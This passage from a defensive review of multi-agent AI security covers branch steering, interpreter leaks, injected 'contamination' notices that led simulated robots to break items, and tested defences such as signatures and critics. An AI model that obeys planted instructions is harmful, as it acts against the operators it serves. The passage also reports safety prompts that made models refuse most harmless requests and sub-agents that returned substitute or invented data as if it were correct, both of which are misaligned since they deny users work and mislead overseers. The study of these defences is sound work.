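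### Outside data that chooses between planned steps

A plan can contain branches, such as "if the item arrived broken, refund it; otherwise, send the case to the warehouse". Outside data cannot add a branch but can determine which one the program takes. A customer who falsely reports a broken kettle selects the refund branch without giving any instruction. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) calls this branch steering.

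Foerster and colleagues studied computer-use agents, which operate ordinary software by looking at the screen and clicking. Because the planner cannot see the screen, it has to prepare for many situations. Its plans contained about 40 branches on average, compared with about four for AgentDojo tasks. Many plans include a step for dismissing cookie notices, so the researchers hid a fake cookie notice in an advertisement. The agent clicked on it, as the approved plan allowed, and landed on the attacker's website. Extra branches help the agent finish its task, but they also give attackers more approved actions to exploit.

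In *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks*, Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues (2026) found that the dual-model pattern offers little protection against these attacks, which succeeded in 94.4% of cases against an ordinary computer-use agent and 89.5% against a dual-model one. They then built COBRA. Before the agent sees any outside content, COBRA fixes which sites and tools each branch may use and which values it may send. Ordinary software then checks every outgoing request against these limits. With COBRA, none of their attacks succeeded, and the agent kept 97% of the dual-model version's performance on harmless tasks.

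That perfect score shows that the software enforces the limits, not that the limits are always right, because the benchmark counts an attack as successful only if the harmful action breaks the limits in force. Zingrillo and colleagues tested computer-use agents rather than teams, but a team could still use the idea, for example by making the retailer's price check a limit on its refund branch.

Peters-Gill and colleagues accept that multi-CaMeL permits branch steering. They argue that this does not violate control-flow integrity as they define it, because the plan already contained every branch, but they acknowledge that it would violate noninterference, a stricter standard.

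### Dependencies that the interpreter misses

Multi-CaMeL's guarantee also relies on the interpreter detecting every way a message could depend on outside data. Multi-CaMeL extends CaMeL's interpreter, in which *The LLMbda Calculus* identifies a gap. For example, a program might have two switches that both start on. If a secret bank balance is high, the program turns off the first switch. If the first switch is still on, the program then turns off the second. Finally, it sends an email if the second switch is on.

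The email goes out only when the balance is high, so anyone who receives it learns that the balance is high. When the balance is high, the program skips the step that would change the second switch. CaMeL tags a value only when the program changes it, so the second switch still counts as public and the interpreter allows the email. In multi-CaMeL, the same gap could let outside data affect the choice of words in a trusted message.

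Peters-Gill and colleagues reply that their security argument concerns the protocol and assumes correct tracking. They concede that their current software may not always track correctly, and list a better interpreter as future work. An outsider cannot simply ask for a program containing this sequence, because the planner writes the program before reading anything from outside. The more likely danger is that an ordinary plan happens to contain it.

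CaMeL has a second leak. When a policy blocks one of its programs, software outside the interpreter tries again. Whether an attempt was blocked can reveal one bit about a secret, so repeated attempts can reveal all of it. Multi-CaMeL, as Peters-Gill and colleagues built it, avoids this leak because it never retries a failed program.

### Teams that are not trees

The proof for multi-CaMeL covers only teams in which each sub-agent has one caller and agents communicate only through calls and replies. The researchers expect the design would also work if several agents could call the same sub-agent. Each new caller would start a fresh conversation, because an old one might contain outside text. They have no proof for agents that talk as equals, send messages in loops or share memory, but they suggest that in these cases too, information should not become more trusted just because it has moved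 between agents.

The retailer's four agents share a record for each customer, so the proof does not cover their current setup. If the agents read that record only through a tool, its contents would stay hidden from their planners, like any other tool result. But Zha and Wang found that many frameworks load stored files into the context automatically. There, a false approval saved last month could reach a planner without passing through either of multi-CaMeL's fields.

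### When a sub-agent returns the wrong data

Accidental errors can become harder to notice when the planner cannot read results. In several AssetOpsBench runs, a sub-agent could not find data for the requested machine or dates and returned data for a nearby machine or period instead. The orchestrator had written its program before the data arrived, and the program treated the substitute as the data requested. Peters-Gill and colleagues report this problem but do not propose a remedy.

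The planner could reduce it by writing a check into its program, such as comparing the order numbers in the lamp customer's case. The planner would not need to read either number, but it would have to write the check before anything had gone wrong.

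## Which simpler designs limit the spread, and what do they cost?

To adopt multi-CaMeL, the retailer would have to replace the planner in each of its agents and describe every tool's output in advance. Simpler designs leave the agents largely as they are and change what the agents can do, what they read or how they exchange messages. None of them comes with a proof, and each lets some errors or attacks through, so most systems will need more than one design.

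### A public-facing agent with few permissions

The retailer already uses the simplest design, which is to give its reply agent no access to payments. OWASP, which publishes software security guidance, listed the most serious risks in agent systems with help from more than 100 experts (OWASP, 2025). According to the security company Aikido, the list introduces a principle of "least agency", which means giving agents only the autonomy they need for safe, limited tasks.

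In *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, Paul and Nandy (2026) tested restricted permissions and three other defences on a team of six agents that analysed companies' financial filings. An orchestrator coordinated the other five, which retrieved documents, ran code, analysed data, checked compliance and wrote the output. The researchers identified 14 routes an attacker could use to plant an instruction and wrote 50 versions of the attack for each. An attack counted as successful if it made an agent act outside its permitted role. The researchers tried every route on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, all now old models, and reported the highest of the three success rates.

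The table groups the results by where the attack took effect. The last column covers cases where the planted text interfered with how the orchestrator assigned work, combined results or decided to stop.

| Defence | User input (3 routes) | Tool results (4) | Messages between agents (4) | Orchestration (3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only a system prompt telling agents to refuse | 19% | 43% | 31% | 28% |
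| Restricted tools | 19% | 34% | 31% | 16% |
| Checks at every handoff | 8.4% | 9.5% | 31% | 22% |
| Signed messages | 19% | 43% | 2.8% | 18% |
| Monitoring who writes to whom | 14% | 38% | 24% | 4.5% |
| All four | 3.8% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 3.4% |

Paul and Nandy report that the four defences together cut the average success rate from 31.2% to 4.2%. Weighting the groups by their number of routes gives the same 31.2% before the defences but 3.2% after, so the published numbers don't quite agree, though the reduction is large either way.

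A more serious limitation is that the attacks did not adapt to the defences. The researchers rewrote failed attacks to get past the agents' original system prompts, then used the same set against the defences. They acknowledge that adaptive attackers may do better. They don't report how many ordinary tasks the protected team completed. Paul and Nandy presented the study at a conference workshop, and nobody appears to have repeated it.

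To restrict permissions, software outside the models checked each tool call against a fixed list for the agent's role. This blocked every attempt to use a forbidden tool, even by an agent the attacker had taken over. But attacks through tool results still succeeded 34% of the time, and attacks through messages succeeded as often as before. An agent can do harm without a forbidden tool, as the retailer's reply agent does when it passes on the false approval.

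The restriction added no running time, since the operator sets the permissions in advance. Its main drawback is extra handoffs. A single agent that could both read complaints and pay refunds would finish the kettle case alone, but the retailer passes it through three agents, any of which may drop or distort a detail.

### A separate context for each agent

In some systems, one model call decides what several agents do next. This makes coordination easy, but it puts everything the agents have read into a single context.

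*When Prompts Control Robots* (Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi, 2026) studied such a system, LLaMAR, in a simulated kitchen. At each step, GPT-4o-mini read what every robot could see and chose an action for each. The robots' task was to put bread, lettuce and a tomato in the fridge. The researchers added a notice to what one robot, Alice, could see. It falsely stated that a mug and an egg were contaminated and that both must be broken immediately. The other robot, Bob, never saw the notice.

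Bob nevertheless carried out hostile actions in three of five runs, and in all five runs of an earlier set with the same arrangement. The model often assigned the breaking to Bob and kept Alice working on the food. When the researchers gave each robot its own model call, containing only what that robot could see, Bob carried out no hostile actions in five runs. Alice's two teammates also carried out none in five runs with three robots.

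Five runs is a small sample, but chance is unlikely to explain the result. If separate calls made no difference, a split as uneven as eight of ten runs against none of five would occur less than 1% of the time. The effect also has an obvious cause, since the notice no longer appeared in the text that determined Bob's actions.

Separate calls did not protect Alice. The team still completed half of the hostile actions, down from 90% with a shared call, and the researchers counted the attack as successful in four of five runs. When both robots saw the notice, Bob carried out hostile actions every time, with shared or separate calls.

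The robots still shared a planner and a memory. In three of the five runs with separate calls, the planner added steps to Bob's list of subtasks, such as breaking the mug. Bob ignored them because they conflicted with the main task. Nagaraja and colleagues then tried twelve other versions of the notice, and only one made Bob do any damage. That version claimed that the egg was spreading salmonella to the bread and lettuce, so breaking it seemed to be part of looking after the food.

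This story entered the shared memory in all five runs and appeared in Bob's stated reasons in four. In one of those four, Bob broke the egg after finishing its own task. In the other three, its actions looked normal, so an operator who watched only the actions would have missed the contamination. Ending each robot's session as soon as it finished its task would have prevented the one hostile action.

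As a simpler measure for systems that keep a shared call, the researchers also suggest putting the agents that read outside text last in the prompt. In ten runs where only the last robot saw the notice, none of the others carried out a hostile action. Nagaraja and colleagues attribute this to the model having already chosen the other robots' actions by the time it reaches the planted text. That explanation is doubtful, because a language model processes its whole prompt before it writes the first action. Without a better explanation, designers have little reason to expect the pattern to hold for other models.

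Separate contexts require one model call per agent instead of one for the team, and each agent knows less about what the others are doing. In the attacked runs, the robots put away 60% of the food with separate calls and 80% with a shared one. Nagaraja and colleagues did not run the separate-call version without an attack, so its effect on performance in ordinary use is unknown.

### Messages limited to fixed fields

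Agents with separate contexts still have to exchange messages. The retailer can restrict these messages by having the reply agent fill in a form and using software to reject anything that doesn't fit. If the form takes an eight-digit order number and one of six complaint types, there are 600 million possible messages, and none of them can contain the claim that head office has approved a refund. Multi-CaMeL also puts outside data in separate fields, but it accepts free text there because the planner never reads it.

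The protection depends on the least restrictive field, so a box for "other details" that accepts any text would let the whole false memo through. Software also has to reject fields it doesn't expect. One of Paul and Nandy's attacks added an instruction to a tool's output in a new field, and the agent that received it acted outside its role in 38% of attempts. The descriptions that tell agents how to use tools need the same care, since instructions hidden there succeeded 42% of the time.

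Developers can force a model to produce a fixed format by giving it a schema, a machine-readable description of the fields. Slack's *Streamlining Security Investigations with Agents*, published in December 2025, describes two drawbacks the company found when using schemas. The run can fail if the format is too complicated for the model, and a model can still fill a correct format with invented content.

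Fixed fields also lose anything their designer did not foresee. Suppose a customer writes that her kettle gave her an electric shock. If the nearest complaint type is "faulty", she gets a refund and nobody at the retailer learns that the kettle is dangerous. One remedy is a type called "something else", which sends the original message to a person instead of another agent.

### Checks at each handoff

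Where agents need to write freely, software can inspect each message before delivering it. Paul and Nandy's version checked the message's structure, used a small model to detect instructions in what should be data, and limited the message's length. The length limit defended against flooding, in which one agent's reply is long enough to push the recipient's system prompt out of its context.

These checks cut attacks through tool results from 43% to 9.5%, but attacks through messages between agents stayed at 31%, even though the checks covered those messages too. Paul and Nandy don't explain this. One possible reason is that messages between agents are supposed to contain instructions. A detector can reasonably treat any command in a financial filing as suspicious, but it can't do the same for messages from an orchestrator, whose job is to send commands.

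Their fourth defence was a separate agent that monitored traffic. It compared each message with a map of who normally writes to whom and flagged unexpected recipients, unusual volumes and steps out of order. This caught most attacks on the orchestrator's coordination, such as those that sent compliance work to the agent that runs code. It would probably miss the kettle customer's memo, because the memo takes the same route as an ordinary refund.

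The checks took a negligible 12 milliseconds per handoff, but false alarms may matter more. The instruction detector flagged 2.3% of harmless content. If that rate applies independently to each message, a system that stops at every alarm would interrupt nearly 30% of harmless 15-message tasks.

Checks for false content also need something to compare the message with, such as the reference answers in Wang's experiment.

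### Making the agents themselves suspicious

Operators can also ask the receiving agents to do the checking. In *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025) simulated a chemistry laboratory run by seven agents. They sent one agent a malicious message intended to make the laboratory's robot cause an explosion. Another agent controlled the robot, so the instruction usually had to spread before it could do damage.

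One study compared giving agents a general safety instruction in their system prompts with giving them a "vaccine", a false memory of having safely handled a malicious request on a different subject. Each defence had a passive version, in which the agent only refused, and an active version, in which it also warned the other agents.

A separate test measured cooperation by the share of unusual but harmless requests that agents accepted. These are the averages for five OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o:

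| Defence | Runs without an explosion | Harmless requests accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% |
| Instruction to refuse | 87.2% | 52.3% |
| Instruction to refuse and warn others | 87.8% | 60.7% |
| Memory of refusing | 83.3% | 87.5% |
| Memory of refusing and warning others | 90.0% | 87.6% |

The safety instructions therefore greatly reduced cooperation, while the implanted memories did not reduce it. The four defences prevented similar numbers of explosions, and with 180 runs for each, chance could account for most of the differences.

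The averages combine very different results from different models. With safety instructions, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o prevented every explosion but accepted only 26.1% of harmless requests with the passive instruction and 16.7% with the active one, down from 91.7%. GPT-3.5 Turbo became less safe, with explosion-free runs falling from 86.1% to 72.2% and 66.7% respectively. GPT-4o mini avoided an explosion in half of its runs with or without the passive memory, and in 86.1% with the active memory. An operator would have to test the defence on the exact model it uses, and probably again after each update.

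Peigné and colleagues did not measure whether the agents still did their research. An agent that refuses odd requests may still work well on normal ones, so the real loss could be smaller than the table suggests. The attacks were also simple, and the researchers did not adapt them to the defences. A warning aimed only at requests to spread something, like the one Papadopoulos and colleagues tested, might preserve more cooperation because it gives agents no reason to distrust other unusual requests.

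Nothing in this approach would help the refunds agent, because an order from the orchestrator to pay £400 isn't an unusual request.

### Reviewed summaries instead of full transcripts

Slack, the workplace chat company, uses AI agents to investigate security alerts. A director agent asks questions, four expert agents search different kinds of data for answers, and a critic agent reviews their findings. Slack first used a single prompt of about 300 words to instruct the model to question its evidence, with mixed success. It then made the questioning a separate task with its own model call, and the behaviour became much more predictable.

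Slack's *Managing context in long-run agentic applications*, from April 2026, explains what passes between the agents. No agent receives the message history from earlier calls. Continuity comes entirely from three documents:

- **The journal**, in which the director records decisions, observations and open questions. Every agent can read it.
- **The review**, in which the critic gives each expert's finding a credibility score from 0 to 1.
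- **The timeline**, in which the critic combines the credible findings into one sequence of events and lists the most important gaps.

Experts must cite the tool call behind each finding, so the critic can open that call and see what the expert searched for and what came back. In one investigation, an expert judged that a system handled its credentials securely, but the critic noticed a credential exposed in a command. The director changed the course of the investigation, and staff referred the problem to the team responsible.

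The critic rated 63% of 170,000 findings as highly plausible or better and 11% as plausible. It judged that the remaining 26% had poor evidence, had no evidence or misread the evidence. If those scores are roughly right, agents that simply forwarded their findings would often mislead each other. But the scores are a model's judgments, and Slack gives no figures on how often the critic is wrong. Slack tries to limit the critic's mistakes by using a stronger model for it than for the experts and asking it only to judge findings already submitted.

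This design is one of the few here that could catch the retailer's honest mistake. A critic that opened the orders agent's lookup could see that the order number differed from the one the lamp customer sent. It could also check what supported the £400 approval and find only the kettle customer's own message.

Slack designed the system to keep long investigations coherent and to remove invented findings, and neither account discusses planted instructions. The critic's access to raw tool results could be a weakness, because an attacker can often influence what appears in a log, for example by choosing a file name. An instruction hidden there could reach the critic directly, and if the director copied it into the journal, every agent would receive it.

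The timeline has a related weakness. Slack argues that an invented finding can survive only if it fits the evidence better than the real observations it competes with. That condition is hard for a random mistake to meet, but an attacker can write a false record designed to meet it.

Reviewing also takes more model calls, and the critic has to read a lot of evidence. Slack keeps the cost down by using cheap models for the experts, a mid-priced one for the critic and an expensive one only for the director, which reads the condensed results. Slack also sees the shorter context as a benefit because agents that see too much of each other's work tend to confirm each other's views.

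### Signed messages

A digital signature proves who sent a message and that nobody has changed it since. The sender's software calculates the signature from the message and a secret key, and the recipient's software checks it with a matching public key. Ordinary encrypted connections protect a message only in transit. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, points out in its guidance that this protection ends when the message reaches a queue, whereas a signature stays with the message however many systems it passes through.

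OWASP lists insecure communication between agents as a separate risk, which Microsoft summarises as faking, intercepting or manipulating messages where identity or integrity checks are weak. Signatures address this risk directly. An outsider who got into the retailer's message queue could not forge an order from the orchestrator without its key. Signatures would also have exposed the man who renamed himself "Chris" if Ash's software had accepted commands only with the real owner's signature.

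A valid signature doesn't stop someone from resending a signed message. If an attacker copies a genuine order to refund £40 and resubmits it, the retailer may pay again. SecureFlag, a company that trains developers in security, recommends adding a one-time number, a timestamp and a task identifier so that recipients can reject repeats. It also advises developers to treat natural-language text as untrusted, even when it comes from internal agents.

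That advice matters because a valid signature doesn't mean the content is sound. In the kettle case, the reply agent did write the summary and the orchestrator did order the payment, so both signatures would be valid. The orders agent's report about the wrong parcel would also have a valid signature.

Paul and Nandy report that signing cut attacks through messages from 31% to 2.8%, and they explain that planted instructions cannot forge a signature. The result is surprising because in one of those attacks, a hijacked agent puts instructions in its own output, which its software would normally sign like any other message. Each signed message also carried a record of the agents that had contributed to it. That record might have helped if recipients used it to reject suspicious messages, but the paper doesn't describe any such rule. Until someone explains or repeats the result, designers should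 not expect signatures to stop an agent from passing on what it has read.

Signing took 3 milliseconds per message in these tests. Managing the keys is a larger burden, since the operator has to issue them, protect them and replace any that leak.

Signatures also don't help with failures that involve no attacker. Security guidance has not always covered these well. In *Extending the OWASP Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide*, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt (2025) found that an earlier OWASP guide had missed several such failures, including reasoning that breaks down between the agent that plans and the agent that carries out the plan. OWASP's newer list includes cascading failures, where a single fault spreads across agents.

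### Quarantine and reset of memory

Restarting the retailer's agents would not remove the false approval from their shared record, so the retailer would also have to clean its stored data.

Quarantining new entries could have limited the problem in advance. Software would hold anything based on outside text in a separate store until a check or a person released it. Paul and Nandy did this with messages, holding back any without a valid signature. Nagaraja and colleagues suggest, but did not test, a stricter version in which each robot has its own memory. That would have closed the route by which the salmonella story reached Bob, but the robots would also have stopped learning from each other where things were in the kitchen.

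Once contamination has spread, the operator can reset memory to an earlier copy, but this works only if that copy is clean. If the retailer keeps copies for a week and takes a month to notice the false approval, every copy contains it. Even a clean copy can contain a link to a document that an outsider still controls, like the constitution that Ash saved. The reset may also erase any implanted memories of refusing attacks, which the operator then has to put back.

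A full reset deletes genuine records along with false ones. If the retailer's software has kept provenance labels, it can instead delete only the entries derived from the kettle customer's message. Without labels, someone has to search the records by hand or accept losing the genuine ones.

The operator also has to know when to act. SC Media reports that OWASP's signs of a cascading failure include rapid spread, effects that cross from one customer's data to another's, and loops that repeat unsafe actions. The false approval is a single entry in one customer's record and shows none of these signs. For contamination like this, controlling what enters memory is safer than relying on noticing the damage.

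### Choosing among the designs

The right combination depends on what outsiders can write, what the agents can do and how freely the agents need to communicate.

If outsiders can only choose from a menu or enter an order number, they have little opportunity to plant instructions. The main danger is false data, so the operator should focus on comparing those entries with its own records. If outsiders can write free text, whether in emails, web pages or logged file names, the operator should assume that someone will eventually take over the agent that reads it. That agent should have few permissions and its own context. Signatures become important when outsiders can also reach the internal message system or run agents on the same network, as on the platform Microsoft Research attacked.

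Powerful tools need limits that don't depend on a model's judgment, such as the retailer's price check or a requirement that a person approve large payments. Slack's agents gather evidence and write reports for staff, so a mistake the critic misses still has to get past a person before anyone acts on it. If Slack let the director shut down accounts by itself, the critic would offer much weaker protection.

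Agents can often do their work without communicating freely. A refund depends on a few facts, so the retailer can use fixed fields for nearly every case and send the rest to staff. An investigation can't rely on fixed fields because nobody knows in advance what the experts will find, so reviewed summaries are a reasonable compromise.

The systems that are hardest to secure combine all three risks. For example, a team of coding agents may read software packages written by strangers, discuss them freely and change a live website. None of the simple designs makes that combination safe, so the operator has to restrict at least one of these activities. It could let the agents read and discuss whatever they like but require a person to approve each change to the site.

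The simplest adequate design for the retailer keeps the reply agent's limited permissions, replaces its summaries with a form, and uses the same form for the shared record. Payment software checks every refund against the purchase price, and the orders agent must return the order number it looked up so that software can compare it with the customer's. A customer who lies about a broken kettle can still get £40 back, as she could from human staff.

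| Design | What it stops | What gets past it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public-facing agent with few permissions | Direct use of powerful tools by a hijacked agent | Requests and false data passed to stronger agents | More handoffs |
| Separate context for each agent | Spread through a shared prompt | Attacks on the exposed agent; spread through messages and shared memory | More model calls; weaker coordination |
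| Fixed fields | Planted commands, if no field accepts free text | False values that fit the form | Loss of anything the form did not foresee |
| Checks at each handoff | Recognisable instructions, odd formats and unusual traffic | Plausible requests and falsehoods on normal routes | False alarms; upkeep of the checks |
| Safety instructions or implanted memories | Some obviously malicious requests | Requests that look like normal work | Much less cooperation with instructions; little or none with memories |
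| Reviewed summaries | Many unsupported or misread findings | Falsehoods that fit the evidence; instructions aimed at the reviewer | Extra model calls; lost detail |
| Signed messages | Impostors and altered messages | Anything a genuine agent sends, true or false | Managing keys |
| Quarantine and reset of memory | Repeated contamination from stored text | Entries that pass the check; contamination older than the last clean copy | Delay; loss of genuine records |
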